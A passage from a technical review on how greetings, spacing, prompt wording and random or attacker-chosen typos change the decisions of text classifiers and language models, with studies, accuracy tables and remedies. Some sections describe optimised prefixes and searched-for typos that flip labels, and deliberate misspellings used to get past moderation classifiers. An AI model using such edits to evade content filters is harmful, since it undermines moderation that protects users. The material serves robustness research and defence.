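Adding a single space changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's predictions, or over 4.5%, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5%, a net loss of about 11 correct answers. Almost all the changes therefore offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling, but a hosted model's output can still vary between runs, so the space may not have caused all of the changes.

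Greetings had a larger effect on accuracy in some models:

| Prefix | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "Hello." | 42.9% | 54.9% | 63.3% | 78.0% |
| "Hello!" | 43.8% | 56.1% | 64.2% | 78.0% |
| "Howdy!" | 39.7% | 54.6% | 62.6% | 78.0% |

In the smallest model, adding "Hello!" raised accuracy by 2 points and adding "Howdy!" lowered it by 2, so a test with only one greeting could have shown either a gain or a loss.

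Salinas and Morstatter tested whether a model's answers flip on the same texts that people find hard to label, using toxicity comments each rated by at least 100 people. The correlation between human disagreement and the variation in the model's answers under small changes was weak, between −0.23 and +0.15. Evidently, a model can be close to switching its label on a text that people don't find ambiguous.

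Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. One group of changes put spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the ends of the prompt. Another added material such as personas and emotional phrases. For each group, the table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful variant, averaged over the six sets:

| Model | Spaces, line breaks or quotation marks | Personas, emotional phrases and similar |
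| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 14.8% |

Picking the worst variant after seeing the results overstates the typical loss, since the worst of several will usually show a drop even if none has a real effect. But chance is unlikely to explain drops of 16% and 22%. Tran's catalogue describes changes at the ends of the text as the most disruptive kind, which was true for three of the eight models tested here. Changes to the words themselves did more harm to the other five.

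*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary classification. They argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from prompts that never state the task. A minimal prompt might give a review followed by "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt states the task and lists the labels. They collected ten prompts of each kind from earlier studies, using GPT-4o to generate any that were missing, and ran them on ten models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The datasets were SST-2, AG News, a seven-emotion set and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

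On the multiple-choice sets, accuracy varied by about 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and 2 to 3 points across the instruction prompts. In text classification, instruction prompts often helped, but on AG News they did worse than minimal ones in every model, at least when the researchers read the label from token probabilities.

The low probabilities of the permitted labels may explain why minimal prompts are so fragile. With these prompts, the labels had probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, because the models assigned most of the probability to other text. Small changes in wording can easily change which of these unlikely labels ranks highest. The fragility may arise mostly in the output step. When Pecher and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the models' internal vectors, it recovered the correct label on SST-2 and AG News about equally well with either kind of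 prompt.

These experiments rewrote the whole prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of adding a phrase in front. Neither does *Safety-Flag* (2026), which reworded the instructions for language models used as content moderators. But it reports false alarms and misses separately, so its figures can be used to test the constant-shift model. A constant shift towards flagging can only add false alarms and remove misses, and a shift away from flagging can only do the reverse.

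| Model and test set | False alarms, before → after | Misses, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% → 49% | 0% → 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, XSTest | 9% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 3% → 6% | 80% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuard | 12% → 13% | 27% → 30% |

The first three rows are consistent with a constant shift. In the second row, the main type of error changed from misses to false alarms. In the last row, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate both rose, which a constant shift can't produce, although the increases are small. Better wording or a new threshold might therefore fix much of the problem for Llama and OLMo but not for Qwen.

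Prefixes chosen by search change far more answers than ordinary ones do. Chen's optimised prefixes flipped 72% to 90% of the targeted answers in one Qwen model, while readable neutral phrases flipped none of the test items.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to delete the phrase before classification. A program can look for openings that many inputs share, but a person needs to approve which ones it deletes, because a common opening such as "I would not recommend" can carry meaning. The training texts need the same deletions. If a classifier learned from texts that all began with "Review:", removing the word only from new inputs makes them differ from the training texts.

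If the phrase has to stay, a developer can adjust the threshold by c, the change in score that the prefix causes. To estimate c, the developer runs the classifier on a few hundred texts, which don't need labels, with and without the prefix and takes the median change in score. This correction is exact for word-count models. For other models, the spread of the changes shows whether a single correction is good enough. The method requires access to the classifier's scores.

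Calibration is a related remedy for prompted classifiers. The developer runs the prompt with an empty text and adjusts the model's probabilities so that every label would be equally likely for that text. In a linear model this would remove the effect of the prompt's wording. It would also remove any legitimate preference for a more common label, which is a drawback if 95% of messages are harmless. Pecher and colleagues found that calibration helped, but that including two solved examples per label in the prompt helped more consistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration was 1.5 points better than solved examples on SST-2 and 8 points worse on AG News.

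Another option is to add prefixes to the training texts while keeping their labels. Suppose we put "Here is a film review:" in front of all five of Jurafsky and Martin's training reviews and retrain the classifier. The phrase then favours "negative" by 0.11 instead of "positive" by 0.85, and "predictable with no fun" is still classified as negative with or without it. Training with one phrase protects only against that phrase, so if the prefixes in later inputs are unknown, the training texts should include many prefixes of different lengths. Each prefix should be equally common under every label, or the classifier will learn to treat it as evidence for a label.

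A developer can also run each text with several prefixes and average the scores, or take a vote if only labels are available. This reduces the influence of any one prefix, but it multiplies the number of model runs and can't remove a shift that all the prefixes cause. Salinas and Morstatter took a majority vote over seven small changes to the prompt, including the greetings. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 45.4% in the smallest Llama model, fell from 57.7% to 57.1% in the middle one, and rose by only 0.1 points in the largest and in ChatGPT. Voting over different output formats, such as JSON and plain text, worked better, raising accuracy by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

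## Random typos in trained classifiers

A typo changes very little of a text, but it can make a whole word unrecognisable to a classifier. How much accuracy drops depends mostly on how many words contain typos and on whether the remaining words still indicate the right label.

### How programs generate typos

Most generators use four edits:

| Edit | "predictable" afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Insertion | predicvtable |
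| Deletion | predctable |
| Substitution | predictsble |
| Swap of neighbouring letters | predicatble |

The simplest programs insert or substitute any letter at random. Keyboard-aware programs use a letter from a nearby key, as in the table, where "v" is next to "c" and "s" is next to "a".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitate human typing errors more closely. Their program, MulTypo, swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, so it could produce "predcitable" but not "predicatble". It is more likely to alter longer words and letters towards the end of a word, and it doesn't change numbers. People judged 15 English sentences altered by MulTypo and 15 altered by a program that didn't account for the keyboard layout. On average, they found 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences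 natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's.

### Why the unit of the rate matters

The damage from a 5% typo rate depends on whether the rate applies to characters or words. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which classifies social media posts about mental health, defines the rate as the chance of altering each character. At 5%, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the rate is instead the share of words altered, 95% of words stay intact.

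| Typo rate | Five-letter words left intact |
| --- | --- |
| 5% of words | 95% |
| 5% of characters | 77% |
| 10% of characters | 59% |
| 15% of characters | 44% |
| 25% of characters | 24% |

MulTypo uses a third definition of typo rate, the number of typos divided by the number of words. A 40% rate leaves at least 60% of words intact, because some words get two typos. This rate therefore damages about as many words as a 10% rate per character.

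MulTypo also rounds the number of typos to a whole number, so at 5% it doesn't change texts of fewer than ten words. "Predictable with no fun" doesn't change at 5% or 10%, and gets one typo at 20%. Because MulTypo weights each word by the square root of its length, that typo falls on "predictable" 39% of the time and on "no" 17% of the time.

### From one typo to several strange tokens

BERT's tokenizer splits a word by taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start, then repeating this on the rest. Suppose "beautiful" is a single token in the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". If someone types "beuatiful", the tokenizer might instead return "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", depending on its vocabulary. Many positive training reviews contain "beautiful", but these four pieces rarely or never appear in this order in the training data. The three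 extra tokens also push "in its downbeat darkness" three positions to the right, which further changes the input if the model uses absolute positions.

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives real examples of how BERT splits misspelled words. "Natuee", a misspelling of "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" becomes "rat" and "hee". A typo doesn't always lengthen the input. "Abd", for "and", is in BERT's vocabulary, so the model receives a single token with the wrong meaning. The paper attributes the damage to pieces such as "nat" having unrelated dictionary meanings. This explanation is incomplete, because BERT's layers interpret each piece in context and could learn that "nat", "ue" and "e" together mean "nature" if the sequence occurred often enough.

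*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that Benamar and colleagues compared the tokens of misspelt words with those of the correct words in two French versions of BERT. The average similarity was 0.19 for legal texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical texts, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those with whole-word tokens tended to be more vulnerable to typos than those that always use smaller pieces, because a single changed character breaks up a familiar word.

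*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) helps to separate unfamiliar tokens from lost information. It tested a fine-tuned encoder that chooses one of 12 topics, alongside TF-IDF, an older method that counts terms and gives rare ones more weight. These are the accuracies on 195 texts:

| Change to the text | Fine-tuned encoder | TF-IDF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| 5% of characters edited | 88.7% | 87.2% |
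| 15% of characters edited | 77.4% | 87.7% |
| All capitals | 76.9% | 88.2% |

Capital letters lowered the encoder's accuracy as much as the heavier typos did, even though they remove no information from the text. Unfamiliar tokens can evidently lower accuracy a lot on their own.

### Why several clues are safer than one

At a 15% typo rate, the TF-IDF classifier made one more mistake than on the original texts. A text about football usually contains many words that suggest sport, and typos rarely damage all of them.

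Suppose a single five-letter word reveals the label. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, typos damage the word 23% of the time. If the text has three such words that suggest the same label, typos damage all three only 1.2% of the time.

Extra sentiment words help less against typos if they disagree. Suppose a review has three negative words and two positive ones, all five letters long and equally strong. If each letter has a 5% chance of a typo and a damaged word no longer counts, the positive words outnumber the negative ones 8% of the time and tie with them 29% of the time. A long review that mixes praise and complaints can therefore be less stable than a short one with one clear opinion.

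In 2007, Agarwal and colleagues tested naive Bayes and another word-count classifier on classifying news stories and newsgroup posts by topic. According to Sperduti and Moreo, misspelling up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected, probably because many of the misspelled words were uninformative and plenty of useful ones remained.

Desai and colleagues compared short and long film reviews. When they deleted eight random words per text, which is roughly what a typo does in a classifier that ignores unknown words, the short reviews suffered far more:

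| Classifier | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FastText | 86.7% → 76.4% | 87.3% → 86.3% |
| Recurrent network | 89.5% → 76.2% | 90.1% → 88.0% |

They attribute the difference to the other informative words in a long review. But changing eight words also alters a far smaller share of a long review. A fairer test would alter the same share of each text.

### Random and chosen misspellings, 2019–2020

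In the best-known early study, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) searched for typos that would make a sentiment classifier fail, rather than adding typos at random. They did not edit short words, very common words, or the first or last letter of any word, so that people could still read the text. Human readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

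| Classifier and its input units | No typos | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network, whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Recurrent network, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

The whole-word classifier lost the least accuracy, although whole-word tokens tend to be a weakness against random typos. It turns nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown word" token, so an attacker has few different inputs to try. With word pieces or characters, each misspelling produces a new input, and one of them may cause a mistake. A random typo produces only one of these inputs, so the variety matters much less.

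In 2020, Desai and colleagues found that random damage could also be serious. They tested several kinds of alteration, including deliberate damage to important words. Across all of these, the largest drops on SST-2 with eight words altered per text were 11.1 points for FastText and 37.9 points for the recurrent network.

Kumar and colleagues used only random typos, replacing a fixed share of characters with neighbours on the keyboard. These are BERT's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

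| Characters replaced | SST-2 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 22.5% | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Here the typo rate was the same for both datasets, and scores fell more on the long reviews, which seems to contradict the argument about multiple clues. However, Kumar and colleagues added typos to the whole dataset before splitting it, so BERT also learned from misspelt text. At a 10% typo rate, an average IMDB review would still contain well over 100 intact words, enough for a simple word-count classifier. Some of the results are below 0.5, about what a coin toss would score. The IMDB figures probably reflect a problem with training more than a lack of evidence in the reviews.

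Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested random and deliberately chosen typos on the same classifier, a fine-tuned version of the encoder Laya that labels short requests to a voice assistant. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered its accuracy on Portuguese requests from 97.3% to 94.4%. A single typo, chosen by searching for the most damaging one, changed 27.5% of the classifier's decisions on a sample of 200, and three chosen typos changed 77.5%. In one English example, the typo in "open temprature" changed the label from a weather query to a request to play music.

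One typo can evidently change even a decision made with very high confidence. Among the decisions that the search changed, the original label had a median probability of 0.9999.

Random typos also weaken a common safety measure, which is to act on a classifier's decision only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and to send the other cases to a person. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions would be right. With the fine-tuned Laya, these thresholds met the target on new clean text but nearly always missed it on misspelt text. Brom and Weigang recommend setting the threshold on text with the same kinds of errors as the real input.

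### BERT compared with a model that reads images of text

PIXEL is an encoder that doesn't use a tokenizer. Software draws the text as an image and cuts the image into small patches, which the model processes in place of tokens. PIXEL learned by filling in hidden patches of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, similar to BERT's training data. The image of "beuatiful" looks much like the image of "beautiful", and both take up about the same number of patches.

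*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026) compares the two on SST-2 and on MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean examples per task and chose the version that did best on clean text. They then tested it on clean examples and on copies with typos from MulTypo, which were the same for every model. RoBERTa was one of several reference models.

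| Accuracy at each typo rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| PIXEL, SST-2 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| BERT, MNLI | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| PIXEL, MNLI | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

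At the 40% typo rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. BERT's input grew by 29.8% and 29.1% as words broke into more tokens. PIXEL's input shrank by about 1%, probably because deleted letters shortened the text slightly.

These percentages make weak models look more robust than they are, because a classifier that guesses has no accuracy above chance to lose. A very small version of PIXEL lost only 0.5 points on MNLI, but it scored just 36.4%, and guessing gives about 33%. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above chance that each model lost. BERT lost 44% of it on SST-2 and 42% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost about 8% and 15%, so PIXEL was still much more robust.

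However, PIXEL was more accurate than BERT only at the 40% typo rate on SST-2, and at no rate on MNLI. RoBERTa beat both models on both tasks at every rate, even though it reads pieces of words, as BERT does. For classifying misspelt English, switching from BERT to a better conventional encoder would have helped more than removing the tokenizer.

The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of PIXEL's label stability. On SST-2 at the 40% rate, they imply a flip rate between 18.8% and 34.2% for BERT and between 2.9% and 31.9% for PIXEL. PIXEL might have changed nearly as many labels as BERT, with most of the changes cancelling out in the accuracy score.

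BERT's score on SST-2 fell by 19 points in both the MulTypo experiment and the earlier one by Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues' 10% rate per character damages about as many words as MulTypo's 40% rate. The agreement may be partly luck, because Kumar and colleagues used F1 and trained on misspelt text.

PIXEL is also much harder to train. The researchers fine-tuned each model on MNLI 60 times, using six learning rates (the size of the training steps) and ten random seeds. All 60 BERT runs learned the task within ten epochs, or passes through the data, but only 33 of the 60 PIXEL runs did. No PIXEL run succeeded at the highest learning rate, although nine of ten did at a slightly lower rate. In a longer experiment, three of ten PIXEL runs stayed near chance. The other seven reached their best accuracy after a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT.

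With only 2,000 labelled SST-2 reviews, PIXEL averaged 65.9% and BERT 89.9%. PIXEL was still unreliable with 24,000 reviews, where two of ten runs ended at about 68% on new reviews despite nearly perfect scores on the training data. Fine-tuning PIXEL on a different language task first helped it learn MNLI. With two seeds that had previously failed, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 without this step. The researchers note that BERT and PIXEL also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison doesn't prove that drawing the text is what makes PIXEL robust.

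### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add typos to the training data. Brom and Weigang randomly edited half of Laya's training requests, with changes that included typos, swapped words and missing accents. Accuracy on similarly altered Portuguese requests rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss from the 96.4% scored on clean text. The gain in English was 0.8 points, and accuracy on clean text didn't fall in either language.

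Training a classifier on random typos does little to protect it against typos chosen to fool it. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on random typos, its accuracy under a single chosen edit fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. Training instead on edits that had already fooled the classifier raised accuracy from 45.8% to only 47.0%. The models learned the misspellings in the training set but failed on attacks against other words.

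Spelling correction handles typos before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters between them, and uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation, so swapping inside letters has no effect on the corrector. The most robust version replaces words it doesn't recognise with "a", which carries no sentiment.

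Placing this corrector before BERT raised its accuracy under one attacker-chosen edit of any type from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. Clean accuracy fell further, from 89% to 84%, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the corrector replaced some correctly spelt names. Another version, which consulted a larger vocabulary, got more words right but protected BERT slightly less, with an accuracy of 73.0% under attack. Its output varied more from one misspelling to another, so the attacker could produce more distinct inputs to BERT.

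Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, accept a larger loss of accuracy on clean text in return for a guarantee against certain typos. They group words that share a possible typo and replace every word in a group with the group's most common word. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If both words are in the same group, the classifier receives "at" for "at", "aunt" and "aut". The typo then can't change the classifier's decision, but the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "aunt".

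Putting every word in one group would give perfect stability and a useless classifier, so Jones and colleagues balance stability against a penalty for merging words. In their formula, merging two words with frequencies ρ₁ and ρ₂ costs

2ρ₁ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂).

If both words have frequency ρ, the penalty for merging them is ρ. If one is a hundred times rarer, the penalty is only about 0.02ρ. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones and keep common words apart.

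Grouping also makes the worst case possible to calculate. Jones and colleagues allow one typo in every word, which gives even "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million variants. After grouping, all the variants of a text usually reduce to a handful of inputs, and to a single one for 66% of SST-2 reviews, so a program can check them all. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

| System | Clean text | Chosen typos |
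| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with grouped words | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The last figure is exact. The other three come from a limited search, so a more thorough attack would lower them further.

Grouping probably loses too much accuracy to be worth using against random typos. It lowered BERT's accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews from 93.8% to 83.1%. In the comparison with PIXEL, ordinary BERT still scored 84.2% with random typos at a rate of 20%. Grouping makes more sense in spam filtering or content moderation, where people misspell words on purpose to get past the classifier.

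Models that read characters or bytes avoid the problem of a typo turning one familiar token into several strange ones, but their inputs are longer. If a text has five times as many characters as tokens, attention takes about 25 times as much computation, although some newer designs reduce this by grouping characters inside the model. The character-based network in the 2019 experiment was also the least accurate on clean text and did worst under attack. PIXEL keeps its input short but has the training problems described above.

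### Do the gains carry over to real typos?

Real misspellings generally do less harm than artificial ones. Sperduti and Moreo describe an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which people retyped questions without correcting their mistakes. Question-answering models lost accuracy on these questions, but on average slightly less than on questions with artificial errors. The 2007 topic classifiers also handled real emails, text messages and call-centre notes better than text with generated typos, apparently because people repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that language models likewise handled MulTypo's realistic errors better than cruder ones, perhaps because their training data contained similar errors.

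Ordinary text also contains few typos. At a typo rate of 5%, the lowest in the comparison with PIXEL, BERT lost 2.4 points on SST-2 and RoBERTa lost 0.6. A remedy that lowers scores on clean text by several points would leave most users worse off.

It is less certain whether the remedies work on real errors. Brom and Weigang tested Laya on the same kinds of edit they had used in training, and Pruthi and colleagues did the same with their corrector. According to Sperduti and Moreo, Heigold and colleagues found in 2018 that translation and grammar-tagging models trained on one kind of artificial error did noticeably worse on others. Real writing also includes misspellings that no keyboard model would produce, such as phonetic guesses and deliberate spellings like "goooood". A corrector that shortens "goooood" to "good" removes a sign of the writer's enthusiasm, which is useful in sentiment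 analysis.

Tests on real misspellings are rare because texts that contain them are hard to collect. A few hundred real messages with typos would be a good start for testing a particular classifier. If someone corrects each message by hand, the developer can run the classifier on both versions, with and without the remedy, and see how much of the accuracy lost to typos the remedy recovers.

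## Random typos in large language models

Typos still reduce the accuracy of large language models, usually by a few percentage points when about one word in ten contains an error. That error rate is several times higher than in ordinary film reviews. Larger models tend to lose a smaller share of their accuracy, but not always fewer percentage points.

### Why broad training data might help, and why it might not

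BERT was trained mostly on edited text, whereas large language models are also trained on forums and comments, where people often misspell words. These models therefore have more chances to learn what the fragments of common misspellings mean. Context also helps, since the first three words of "predictable with no fnu" leave few plausible readings of the last.

Most random typos are new to the model. There are 275 ways to replace one letter of "predictable", and few of them are common misspellings. Typos in names are even harder to handle, since a model may not recognise the cricketer Virat Kohli in "Kohil scores again", and a typo that turns "Iran" into "Iraq" leaves no visible error. Short texts also provide less context, and in a decoder the tokens of a misspelt first word can't use the words that follow.

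*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how quickly performance falls as text gets noisier. Models with very different architectures declined along nearly the same curve under word-level noise, such as dropped words, but along separate curves under character edits. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, because one edit changes how it splits the whole word, which disturbs the token sequence more than deleting the word would. They found that the training objective mattered more than the architecture. Eight encoders that had responded very differently to noise followed a common curve after a short round of contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors.

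### Short texts

In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) put a typo in one word of each review and asked ChatGPT to label the review positive, negative or neutral. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 61.3% on film reviews from SST, which averaged 19 words, and from 89.4% to 76.4% on Amazon reviews, which averaged 50. In one example, changing "short" to "shoAt" in a sentence of praise changed the label from positive to negative.

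The SST figure probably comes from only 31 reviews. The paper lists 1,101 reviews, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives the reported accuracy of 0.6129. The two SST scores match 25/31 and 19/31, and the paper's other SST accuracies are also fractions of 31. The drop would then be six reviews, which is barely significant on McNemar's test even if no label changed from wrong to right. Ouyang and colleagues also call the altered reviews adversarial, so the typos may not have been purely random. They report that ChatGPT's replies to identical input could vary, but not how often the labels of unchanged reviews flipped.

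Results for newer language models on misspelt SST reviews are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests averaging about seven words. Brom and Weigang found that typos and mixed errors in 10% to 20% of words lowered the score of Jev, the commercial model that chooses among named options, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Many of these requests would have had no typo, whereas every review in the ChatGPT test had one.

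The same experiment suggests that broad training helps with noisy text. On clean text, the fine-tuned encoder Laya was more accurate than Jev by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English. On noisy text, Laya led by at most 0.5 points, and under the heaviest noise in English it trailed by 2.7.

The most accurate model on clean text isn't necessarily the most robust. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models on short requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best overall accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typos. They used only one random draw of typos, so a different model might lose the least with another draw.

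*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports flip rates for models that, like Jev, choose among options. The test edited 20% of characters, which leaves only about a third of five-letter words intact. The flip rate was 16.0% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% for a model in the same series with 4 billion and 6.0% for a different model with 9 billion.

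The number of clues in the text affected robustness to typos at least as much as model size did. In the smallest model, typos flipped at most 3% of labels on descriptions of patients, where several symptoms usually indicate the same answer. On HANS, a set of short sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words, typos flipped 28% of labels and lowered accuracy by 16 points. HANS has two labels, so about 22% of answers went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right.

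The flip rate also varied with the output format: for Qwen3.5-4B, it was 10.7% when the model answered with a single token and 14.9% when it answered in JSON.

### Multiple-choice and inference tests

Romanou and colleagues also tested typos on their six sets of multiple-choice questions. Their settings were severe, giving each word a 50% chance of being altered. These are the average scores without solved examples:

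| Model | Original | With typos | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models lost slightly fewer points, but GPT-5 lost as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The two commercial models are no longer current, so the table can't show how today's best models would do.

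Inserting runs of spaces at random lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points, more than typos did, even though it removed no letters.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages with MulTypo, their generator of realistic typing errors. The next table gives the results for one of them, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in English, German, French and Hindi. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Belebele tests reading comprehension, MMMLU tests knowledge and MGSM consists of mathematics problems.

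| Typos per 100 words | XNLI | Belebele | MMMLU | MGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 49.3 | 64.9 | 37.5 | 42.7 |
| 70 | 43.2 | 61.9 | 31.3 | 38.8 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the results of all their models that natural language inference is relatively robust to typos and mathematical reasoning is fragile. For this model, that conclusion depends on whether we correct for guessing. Between the lowest and highest typo rates, the model lost 56% of its accuracy above chance on XNLI, which has three labels, and 28% of its score on MGSM, where guesses are almost never correct.

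The researchers also tested real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. At the 70% rate, these did more harm than MulTypo's errors, lowering the XNLI score to 38.8 and the Belebele score to 52.7. Studies usually find that real misspellings do less harm than artificial ones. The result may differ here because the Wikipedia collection includes cases where one word was replaced by another with a different meaning.

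Typos did less damage in English than in most other languages. At the 10% typo rate, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models gained 2.0% in English and lost 11.9% in Russian.

### Does size help?

How robust a model family appears to typos depends partly on how we measure the loss. Zhao and colleagues report the share of its average score that each family loses at a 10% typo rate, and we can calculate the loss in points from their figures. The averages include mathematics and translation tasks.

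| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost almost the same number of points as the smallest ones. Their percentage losses were much smaller, mainly because they started with higher scores.

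Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear link between model size and robustness. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in four sets of multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, the largest loss was 10.6%, in Phi-3.5-mini. On MUSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, it was 9.8%, in Phi-4, one of the largest models tested. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 2B scored slightly higher with typos than without.

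Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models are vulnerable because they learned largely from synthetic and filtered text, which contains few errors. That would fit the idea that misspellings in the training data help models handle typos, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. Gains in weak models on hard tests are also poor evidence of robustness, because those models may be mostly guessing.

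These results suggest that size helps modestly within a family, but that differences in training can matter more than size between families. Two other common ways to improve a model don't reliably help with typos. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised their scores but not their robustness, and that adding up to five solved examples to the prompt hardly changed the loss from typos. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, solved examples reduced the loss from 9.3 to 5.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B but increased it from 7.5 to 18.3 points in Qwen 3 32B.

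### When one wrong key changes several characters

People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, and software called an input method editor converts the letters into Japanese characters. One wrong key can therefore change much more than one character. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five kinds of input error on 384 four-choice questions. They altered 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question and left the answer choices unchanged. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters:

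| Error | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60.9% |
| Two Roman letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One Roman letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits instead of narrow ones | 61.0% |

Typos that garbled Japanese words reduced performance the most. On JCommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, replacing a letter lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 73.0%.

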